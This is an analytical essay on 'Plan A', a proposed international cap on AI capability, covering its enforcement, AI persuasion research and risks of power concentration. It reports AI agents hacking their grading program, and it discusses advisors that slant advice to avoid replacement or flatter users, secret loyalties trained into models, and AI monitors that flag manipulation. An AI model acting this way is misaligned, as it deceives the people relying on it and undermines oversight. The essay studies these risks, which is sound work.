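Plan A's main answer to the compute overhang is to destroy the new chips if the deal fails. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says the plan could do without it, at greater risk. He thinks frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway once they could no longer see what was happening inside, and that destroying the chips with kill switches would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes.

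Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within days, because a fast intelligence explosion might be over by then. The cheating country could also copy its AI systems and research to a safe place just before it lost its data centres. If there were a third strong AI power, such as Europe, it could keep some of its data centres within reach of the US and others within reach of China, so that neither country could destroy them all without the other's help.

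He worries most that the government meant to enforce the deal would hesitate. In nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation discourages a first strike, but in Plan A the first strike is the punishment for cheating. If China caught the US cheating and destroyed its data centres, the US would destroy China's, so fear of retaliation would discourage China from enforcing the deal. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy.

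China would have a further reason to hesitate. According to Forethought, in 2040 the US would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, divided in the pre-deal proportions of 80 percent for the US and 8 percent for China. After mutual destruction, only the stored chips would be left, and China's compute would fall from more than half of the US total to a tenth of it.

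Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, which would make the threat more credible. But it would be strange to protect a reflection period by letting AI systems decide whether to destroy most of the economy, since the period is supposed to leave major decisions to people.

Davidson would rather stop making more chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas under Plan A they would have to persuade people to destroy very valuable chips. The main drawback is that better software might make AI systems reason in ways people cannot read. Plan A also objects that software, unlike chips, leaks to covert projects. Davidson agrees that leaks are a problem and is unsure which approach is safer overall, but he leans towards starting with software.

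A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further and destroying the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding the industry and training leading systems again might then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to repair a broken deal. One Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips would be a greater threat if few other chips existed. Keeping human-level AI advisors for more than a few years would also require some factories to stay open to replace worn-out chips.

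### An algorithm that needs few chips

All these measures work because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. Another participant in the same discussion thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controls on data centres would then be of little use. The human brain is some evidence that such an algorithm is possible. One commenter put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a single H100 chip can do.

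The AI Futures Project thinks a sudden discovery of this kind is unlikely. People have been thinking about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and improvements that work with very little compute have been rare. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. But the risk would add up over a long pause. A discovery with a 2 percent chance of happening each year would have about an 18 percent chance within ten years and a 64 percent chance within fifty.

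The participant who raised the objection would therefore restrict AI knowledge as the US has restricted knowledge of nuclear weapons and military radar. Researchers would need security clearances, and publishing certain ideas would be a serious crime. This might delay a breakthrough, but Kokotajlo replied that it would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the discussion that if only the US and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm, each could also run superintelligence without the other's knowledge.

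### Who would decide what counts as a violation?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan explains how governments would watch each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries.

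The critique points out that agreements normally exist to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures for settling disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. Two countries would want to know what would happen in a small dispute before giving each other the power to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and that the group would welcome proposals for a better procedure. That answers the charge that the plan would be worse than nothing, but the lack of a procedure could still stop governments from signing.

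Violations would also be hard to recognise, because a dangerous advance in AI might show up only as a disagreement among experts, whereas both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch. The critique adds that a government might destroy the data centres for another reason, such as believing that its rival's economy depended on them more than its own did.

Small violations might never lead to a crisis. A commenter on the announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. American regulators are slow to notice, and by the time they complain, European and American companies have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The commenter thinks rules on algorithms could at most halve the speed of progress, and is more confident that governments can control physical things such as chips and factories.

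A fixed cap would cause fewer disputes than Plan A's rising ceiling, because governments would not have to negotiate each increase. But they would still argue about whether a new method had taken a model past human level, especially if that level were vaguely defined. Limits on chips and computation would give them less to argue about.

### Where governments stand

In October 2026, Newton reported that the US government opposed limits on how capable AI may become. Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, said when the plan came out that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to people who would probably not listen. Axios reported his remark in *First look* (2026), which *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* cited as an example of how people would shorten the plan to "slow everything down".

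However, the government has been willing to intervene in particular cases. Mowshowitz writes that the White House's response to Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, involved slowdowns and would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. This suggests official positions can change quickly after a frightening event. But slowing down one company's model is much easier than holding a whole industry at a fixed level of capability for years.

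The companies have become more open to government limits. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of something like Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for an unrestricted race from 30 to 20 percent.

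It is less clear what China would accept. Plan A assumes China would sign because China is losing the race, but according to the critique, China probably does not see itself that way. The critique puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the US would then have more. Other commentators think China would agree to equality but not to permanent American superiority, while the US would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that a deal both would accept would be hard to find, and would like to hear more Chinese views.

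Under Plan A, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, and the US would have to share its algorithms. An American president might find a human-level cap easier to accept without these concessions, but China would then have less reason to agree.

Both governments might comply more readily if they believed that nobody could control superintelligence. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, thinks it should have challenged the idea of a race with China more directly, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right. A shared fear would reduce the temptation to cheat, though perhaps not remove it. One commenter on the plan argued that governments that considered AI very dangerous would agree on a lower cap, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it.

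Kokotajlo also regrets that in the scenario almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the US should start with serious rules at home, which would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. The US could not hold a cap alone for much longer than its lead lasted, but it could use that time to test inspections on its own companies and show China how they work.

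Governments could also decide in advance what would change their minds. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon, suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of them appeared within a set time, both sides would become more open to a slowdown or pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement, since AI has already passed several points that people once considered obvious red lines.

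## Would people be able to check and resist advice from human-level AI?

A cap is meant to keep AI advice at a level that people can follow, question and reject. It is already doubtful that people can resist AI persuasion. Chatbots far weaker than superintelligence change people's political opinions more than champion debaters do, and the people they persuade can rarely tell when a claim is false. A cap would help experts more if they have time to go through an AI advisor's reasoning, though it would not make the advisor honest.

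### Three ways an advisor could mislead people

A company, party or government may build an AI advisor to persuade its users. It might, for example, instruct a chatbot to favour lifting the cap whenever the subject comes up. Because someone chose that aim, investigators can look for the instruction.

An advisor may also tell people what they would like to hear, even if nobody intends it to. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. It is also easier to measure whether advice pleased users than whether it was true, so a developer who trains an advisor on users' ratings may end up with one that agrees with everybody.

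Finally, an advisor may have acquired aims of its own during training, such as avoiding replacement, and may slant its advice to serve them. Publishing the advisor's instructions would not reveal such aims, because nobody wrote them down.

Flattery may be the hardest of these to resist because people enjoy it. They might even ask for it, by telling an advisor to screen out opinions they find repugnant, some of which could be correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how ratings can reward bad advice. In its experiment, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Participants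 rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, and their trust in AI increased more. This was not quite flattery, because they had not made up their minds beforehand, but training an AI on those ratings would have favoured the misleading advisor.

### How persuasive AI already is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the persuasion experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

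In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared AI with people who earned money for persuading others. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9 percent of the time.

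People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who argued for the wrong answer lowered accuracy only to 62.4 percent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive as humans overall but better at misleading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against expert persuaders rather than quiz takers or crowd workers. Its 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, but AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Then 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against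 the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters at changing opinions. When the canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

Text chats between strangers suit AI well, and humans may do better face to face or with people who already trust them. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window. Opinions about familiar candidates seem harder to shift than opinions about policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

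The effects also fade. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but people would consult advisors throughout a reflection period, and nobody has tested whether months of conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

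### What makes AI persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what affected persuasiveness. The table gives the change in persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change to the AI | Change in effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | +1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training | +3.5 |
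| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will find and exploit each person's weak spots. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm that fear. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked it, though the margin of error ran from 26 to 161 percent.

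However, this comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is both a machine and better informed. The paper originally reported that informed GPT-4 also beat uninformed GPT-4, which would have shown that the information helped, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Personal information may still help a little, and none of these experiments tested the effect of years of private conversations with an advisor, which are very different from six demographic facts.

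The number of factual claims seems to matter much more. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. Debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

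This explanation may not fit every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to rely on information made some models more persuasive but made GPT models less persuasive. Confident wording may also influence people. In the quiz experiment, Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of these words.

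### What happens to the truth

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of these, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to be why people were persuaded. In one test, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may come from the model producing as many claims as it can. If so, a rule requiring accuracy would make persuasive advisors more truthful without making them much less persuasive.

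People were very bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were as likely as true ones to make people feel they had learned a lot. Checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours, far longer than the typical 14-minute conversation.

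An advisor can also mislead people without making any false claims that a fact-checker could catch. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied AI shopping assistants told to promote sponsored products and hide that they were doing so. Hidden persuasion worked 41 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for open persuasion, but people rarely noticed it. It worked best when the assistant added warnings about the other products or described them flatly. An advisor on superintelligence could do the same by listing every danger of keeping the cap and giving each danger of lifting it one dull sentence.

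### Would a cap on ability limit persuasion?

A cap on general ability would limit persuasion only slightly. If the trend in the 2025 experiments continued, a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would make a conversation about 4.8 points more persuasive. A cap could prevent that increase, but a company could still make its models more persuasive by changing their post-training. Different post-training made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another of about the same size.

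Small models can be persuasive too. Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as massive commercial ones. One such model, Llama-3.1-8B, took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is below the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, one of the strictest proposed. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

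That result is slightly less alarming than it sounds, because the second model, which picked the replies, was a specially trained GPT-4o. Running the whole system on a laptop would require a much smaller model, which might pick worse replies. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and any human-level cap would permit far stronger ones.

In text conversations, AI is already superhuman at persuasion, though it is not yet superhuman in general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 275 people as persuaders in their first two 2026 experiments, and none was reliably better than the AI. A cap at human-level persuasion would already rule out the way these models normally write.

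Nobody has observed an AI that can talk anyone into anything, although the word "superhuman" can suggest that ability. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of human persuaders. More than half of the opponents who talked with the AI still did not support the policy. Some theories of communication also hold that there are psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. A superintelligence might get around those limits in ways today's systems cannot, so a cap could still prevent something much worse than the experiments have found.

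Limits on how an advisor talks would affect present-day persuasion more directly. AI was no more persuasive than the debaters when its length and speed were limited to the equivalent of about 36 words a minute, far slower than most people read. Few people would want every answer on tax law that slowly. A government could apply the limits only to conversations about elections or the cap itself, or let people choose a short answer first and ask for more. Shorter answers would also give people fewer claims to check.

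### The same slant for millions of people

Even an AI advisor no more persuasive than a good canvasser would have far more influence, because it would talk with far more people. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. If 100 million people each consulted the advisor once a day, it would hold as many conversations daily as 10,000 of those canvassers had held in their careers.

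Human advisors also lean in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out. Suppose 10,000 advisors have independent slants, each typically pushing opinion 5 points one way or the other. Their average slant would typically be 5 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.05 points. A single AI advising everyone with a slant of that size would push them all the full 5 points in the same direction. Human slants are not independent, since advisors read the same newspapers and go to the same universities, but they differ much more than those of copies of one model.

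A much smaller push could decide a close vote. If 100 million people voted on whether to build superintelligence and 51 percent were opposed, an advisor could reverse the result by changing the minds of just over one voter in a hundred. No voter would notice anything unusual in their own conversation, and researchers would have to compare thousands of conversations to find the slant.

People could notice a slant more easily if they saw what an advisor left out. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* explains how chatbots make omissions harder to see than search engines do. A search engine ranks its sources, but a chatbot combines them into one account and settles their disagreements for the reader. This may hide a dispute between two clinics from someone asking a medical question, and it could hide the disagreement about whether to build superintelligence from people who are supposed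 to be considering it during the period of reflection.

Suspicion of a rival country's AI might protect people less than governments expect. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's persuasiveness did not depend on which country people thought it came from. If the reflection period involved both the US and China, each government would have to consider the other's AI advisors as well as its own. Whoever controlled a popular AI advisor could greatly influence the decision about superintelligence, even if everyone had equal access to that advisor.

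### Can people rely on capped advisors?

An advisor must also be honest in work that involves no persuasion, and AI agents are not always. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei, a swarm of agents tried to hack the program that graded them.

Even rare cheating would be a problem for a ministry that used advisors every day. If each task carried an independent 1 percent chance of cheating, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks. At 4 percent per task, that chance would be 98 percent. Hacking a grading program differs from giving dishonest advice about superintelligence, and ordinary work may give an advisor fewer reasons to cheat. But a report that cites an analysis the advisor never ran could do serious damage if a minister relied on it.

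A cap on ability would not by itself make advisors more reliable. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models made more accurate claims when all had the same post-training, so a low cap could make advisors less accurate. Accuracy varied widely among commercial models, which developers had trained in different ways. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier. How developers train an advisor may therefore matter more than the exact level of the cap.

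A government could have several AI advisors check each other's work, preferably with rival advisors working separately and any checking advisor given no task except to find mistakes. Advisors working as one team towards a shared score would provide little check, because each would gain by not reporting the others' cheating.

Rival advisors would also need to make different mistakes. If two advisors each miss a serious error 10 percent of the time, both will miss it 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always have the same blind spots, which is no better than having one advisor. Advisors from different companies may share many blind spots because they learn from much of the same text. Their makers might also all profit if people lifted the cap.

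### What people could still check

The persuasion experiments mostly show how ordinary people react during a short conversation. A government deciding about superintelligence could take months, pay experts to check the claims, and publish the advisors' reports for critics to challenge. Knowing more about the issue may also help a little. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

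People can also learn to distrust an advisor. In the quiz experiment, Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because it became less persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. After people had seen through one of Claude's attempts to mislead them, they followed its suggestions 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent, but they did not become similarly wary of human persuaders.

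This is good evidence for giving advisors a public track record. Before using an advisor on questions about the cap, a government could test it for a year on forecasts and factual questions that have clear answers. But a good record would be weaker evidence about moral advice. People often caught Claude because they were confident of the right answer, and there is no established answer to a question such as whether humanity should want superintelligence. An advisor with its own aims could also answer every test question honestly and slant only the advice that affected those aims.

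A cap would help most when people have to judge advice by checking the reasoning behind it. Suppose an AI advisor argues that a new alignment method is safe. If the advisor is no more capable than the best human researchers, they can follow its argument, repeat the experiments and look for false assumptions. They may be unable to find a flaw, even with unlimited time, if the advisor is far more capable than any of them. A cap therefore lets people check an advisor's reasoning, but only if the advisor writes little enough for them to read and includes the evidence against its conclusion.

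Other AI systems could do some of the checking, even if they were weaker than the advisor. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with the help of an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. For some participants, a second, less capable AI monitored the conversation and privately warned them when it detected possible manipulation. People made the choice that matched the first AI's hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without the warnings and 30.4 percent of the time with them. This supports giving one AI the sole job of checking another.

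When the first AI was honest, however, the warnings made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice. The warning system had the most trouble in a scenario about choosing between two job candidates, where it often flagged a fair discussion of their strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Deliberation about superintelligence would consist largely of discussions like that. If a warning system flagged every mention of a trade-off as manipulation, honest advice would be harder to use, and people might start to ignore the warnings.

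None of these experiments gave people two equally capable advisors that argued for opposite conclusions. This is perhaps the most important test still to run, because much of the case for a human-level cap depends on such contests. Each advisor might cancel out the other's advantage in the number of claims it can make, leaving people to judge the evidence. Or people might face twice as many claims as they could check, and tend to believe whichever advisor sounded more certain.

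### Safeguards that have some evidence behind them

Telling people that an advisor is an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels on 1,500 British adults who talked with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Almost all participants knew they were talking to an AI anyway.

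A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. People in this group stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so leaving early doesn't explain the drop. They also argued back more and described the chatbot as more manipulative.

A general warning may help people resist persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans and told some of them that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 percent. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no clear further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, which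 matters if people are also to benefit from good advice.

Governments could therefore require companies to display a warning and publish each advisor's instructions, at very little cost. But half of the persuasive effect would remain, and people might stop noticing a warning they saw every day. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that "sponsored" labels and upfront warnings did not stop shopping assistants from steering people, and they recommend independent audits of the assistants' instructions and behaviour. Political advisors would need audits too, because a company that wanted to mislead people could publish false instructions.

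Banning AI from using personal information to persuade people would be a reasonable precaution, but current evidence suggests it would achieve less than many people expect. It might also stop an AI advisor that knows a reader is a nurse from explaining a biological risk in familiar terms. A narrower rule could let an advisor adapt its explanations but require it to give everyone the same conclusions and main counterarguments.

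Independent evaluators could test whether an AI follows such a rule. Forethought's essay proposes that they check whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether it becomes evasive on subjects where its developer has something to gain. They could pose in turn as a socialist, a general and a priest, ask an AI advisor about lifting the cap, and compare its answers. This could reveal flattery as well as a deliberate slant.

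The essay also suggests measuring whether people become better or worse at answering questions after they talk with an AI. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's misleading arguments reduced people's accuracy by 15 percentage points, which shows that such a test can work. Because the test measures an advisor's effect on people, it could detect advice that misleads through selection or emphasis even when every sentence is true. It could also detect a slant that comes from the advisor's own aims, unless the advisor recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

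## Would a cap spread power or concentrate it?

A cap would stop any company or government from using superintelligence to get far ahead of everyone else, and it would give weaker rivals time to catch up. But a few people might still be able to take over a country with AI no cleverer than a capable human, if that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The people in charge of the cap would also gain power. Whether a cap spreads power therefore depends less on its exact level than on who has to follow it and what work AI is still allowed to do.

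### How followers could catch up

Without a cap, the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how that company could keep its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. Its executives might be the only people with help from superhuman AI in political strategy, hacking and weapons design. If many groups had the same help, they could keep one another in check.

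A cap gives developers behind the leader a fixed target. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model to just over 40 organisations because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company expected rivals to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. In a race, the leader uses those months to build something stronger. A cap prevents this, so rivals catch up and the leader can't pull ahead again.

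Plan A depends on a cap spreading power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI would become a commodity once several companies in several countries reached the ceiling. Customers could choose among many equivalent products and see how each company trained its own, much as they can read the ingredients on a food label. He thinks this would stop a few large companies from using armies of AIs to manipulate elections.

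Countries trying to catch up would still need chips. In late 2025 the US controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent, the EU 5 percent and all other countries the remaining 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, but a country without large data centres would have to rent computing power from one that had them.

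### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who follow orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn others. Forethought fears that AI loyal to one person could replace them.

Suppose a plot needs 200 helpers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. If AI did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance of keeping the secret would rise to 82 percent. Real plotters choose their helpers carefully, and one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, so the true figures would differ. But the need for many helpers is a considerable protection, and AI no cleverer than those helpers could remove it by doing their jobs without objecting.

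Solving alignment would not remove this danger. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what people intend, a dictator could use the same methods to make it serve one person.

Forethought's analysis concerns stronger AI than a low cap would allow: systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Plan A would pause at about the level where AI starts to surpass those experts. A human-level cap is therefore reassuring only if the routes to power would fail without superhuman ability.

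### Which routes need superhuman AI?

An elected leader who wanted to dismantle democracy from within would need the least capable AI. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against every political opponent. AI could also replace officials who might refuse improper orders, for example at an electoral commission. A system as good as a competent clerk could do much of this work. Superhuman ability would matter more for winning elections by landslides or finding legal loopholes that no lawyer had noticed, and a cap could prevent those uses.

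A military coup would not need a brilliant AI either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The robots only have to be about as capable as the soldiers they replace. They would not have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The main obstacle is hardware, because robots that can fully replace soldiers do not yet exist, though human-level AI could help people design them.

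The head of an AI company might instead give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while working for the executive. The executive could order the AIs that do the company's research to build this loyalty into the next model, and that model could pass it on to its successors until one of them controlled weapons. Forethought judged in 2025 that trained deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting it took a lot of technical work. Human-level AI researchers could do that work without any human colleagues finding out. Hiding the result from good auditors might take greater skill, and a cap would help the auditors if it kept the company's AI no stronger than theirs. A ban on using AI for AI research would help even more.

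Someone could also hack into military systems. This requires a large advantage over the defenders, which no fixed level of ability guarantees. A cap would make such an advantage less likely by giving defenders access to equally good AI. But if one company's AI had designed most of a country's weapons, the weapons might share the same few flaws, and a large number of expert-level hackers might find them before the defenders did.

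The most demanding route is to build an army in secret. Forethought imagines a company whose AI runs factories and designs weapons so quickly that its chief executive has thousands of small armed drones before the government can react. No single AI would have to be superhuman, so a cap on how capable each system is would not prevent this. But the company would need a vast number of AIs to do years of research in months, so limiting how many copies work together and inspecting data centres would probably stop it.

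A cap on AI ability therefore does the least to stop a leader who fills the ministries and the army with obedient AI. To prevent that, a government needs rules about which jobs AI may do and whose orders it must refuse.

### A limit on release would favour insiders

A cap that applied only to released models could also fail to spread power. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some people in the companies see this as a solution. The companies could still sell products for science, mathematics and business.

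Companies already use models they do not intend to release. In August, Anthropic reported that its staff heavily used one called "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that training such exploratory models was a normal part of its research (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos, so this example does not show a dramatic gap. But outsiders learned of the model because Anthropic chose to describe it. When Forethought examined the matter in 2025, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do.

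If a government banned only the release of models above human level, the gap between companies' internal models and public ones could keep growing. On *TasteVal*, the test of choosing AI experiments, AI's efficiency has been doubling about every three months. If internal models kept up that pace for a year while public models did not improve, the internal models would be 16 times as efficient at this work. Other skills may improve more slowly, but a company would not need a sixteenfold advantage in political strategy or law to outmanoeuvre a legislature that had only the public model.

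Access could also narrow within companies. Many employees can now use internal models because they need them for research. If AI took over the research, executives could restrict the strongest models to themselves, perhaps for good security reasons, and the people most likely to object would already have lost their jobs.

Companies have the strongest safety reasons to hold back their most dangerous models, which could make a rule that limits only what they sell look more attractive than it is. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It also does not make the company's leaders less powerful. A cap meant to spread power has to limit what companies train and use, as well as what they sell.

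### The power to run the cap

Somebody would have to set the cap, license data centres and decide who was exempt. A government could delay a licence for a company whose owner supported the opposition, or set safety requirements that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

Exemptions are probably the greater danger. Researchers might want to study models above the cap, and intelligence agencies would say they needed them to keep up with foreign rivals. Forethought expects heads of state and military leaders to demand special access on national security grounds. With rivals free to catch up, Anthropic's lead with Mythos was likely to last no more than 18 months. If the law held everyone else at the cap, an exempt project could keep and widen its lead for as long as the exemption lasted.

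Plan A's threat to destroy data centres might give each of two to five powers a pause button that stops advanced computing for everyone, including itself. Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks this is much better than letting a few powers cut off the people they consider dangerous while exempting themselves. Similarly, a government bound by its own cap on AI would have less to gain from setting it unfairly low.

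### Plan A's measures and their critics

The AI Futures Project tries to prevent concentration of power in three main ways: AI companies would have to publish their research, other companies and countries would catch up, and citizens would receive a share of the wealth.

Publication is meant to expose secret loyalties. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that people can inspect training code and data much more easily than a finished model, whose weights are still mostly unreadable numbers. With publication, anyone could check whether a company had trained its AI to favour the company or its chief executive. But one of the plan's authors conceded in the discussion below the response that most of the training data would be in a closed database, which only AIs could fully audit. People would then have to trust those AIs.

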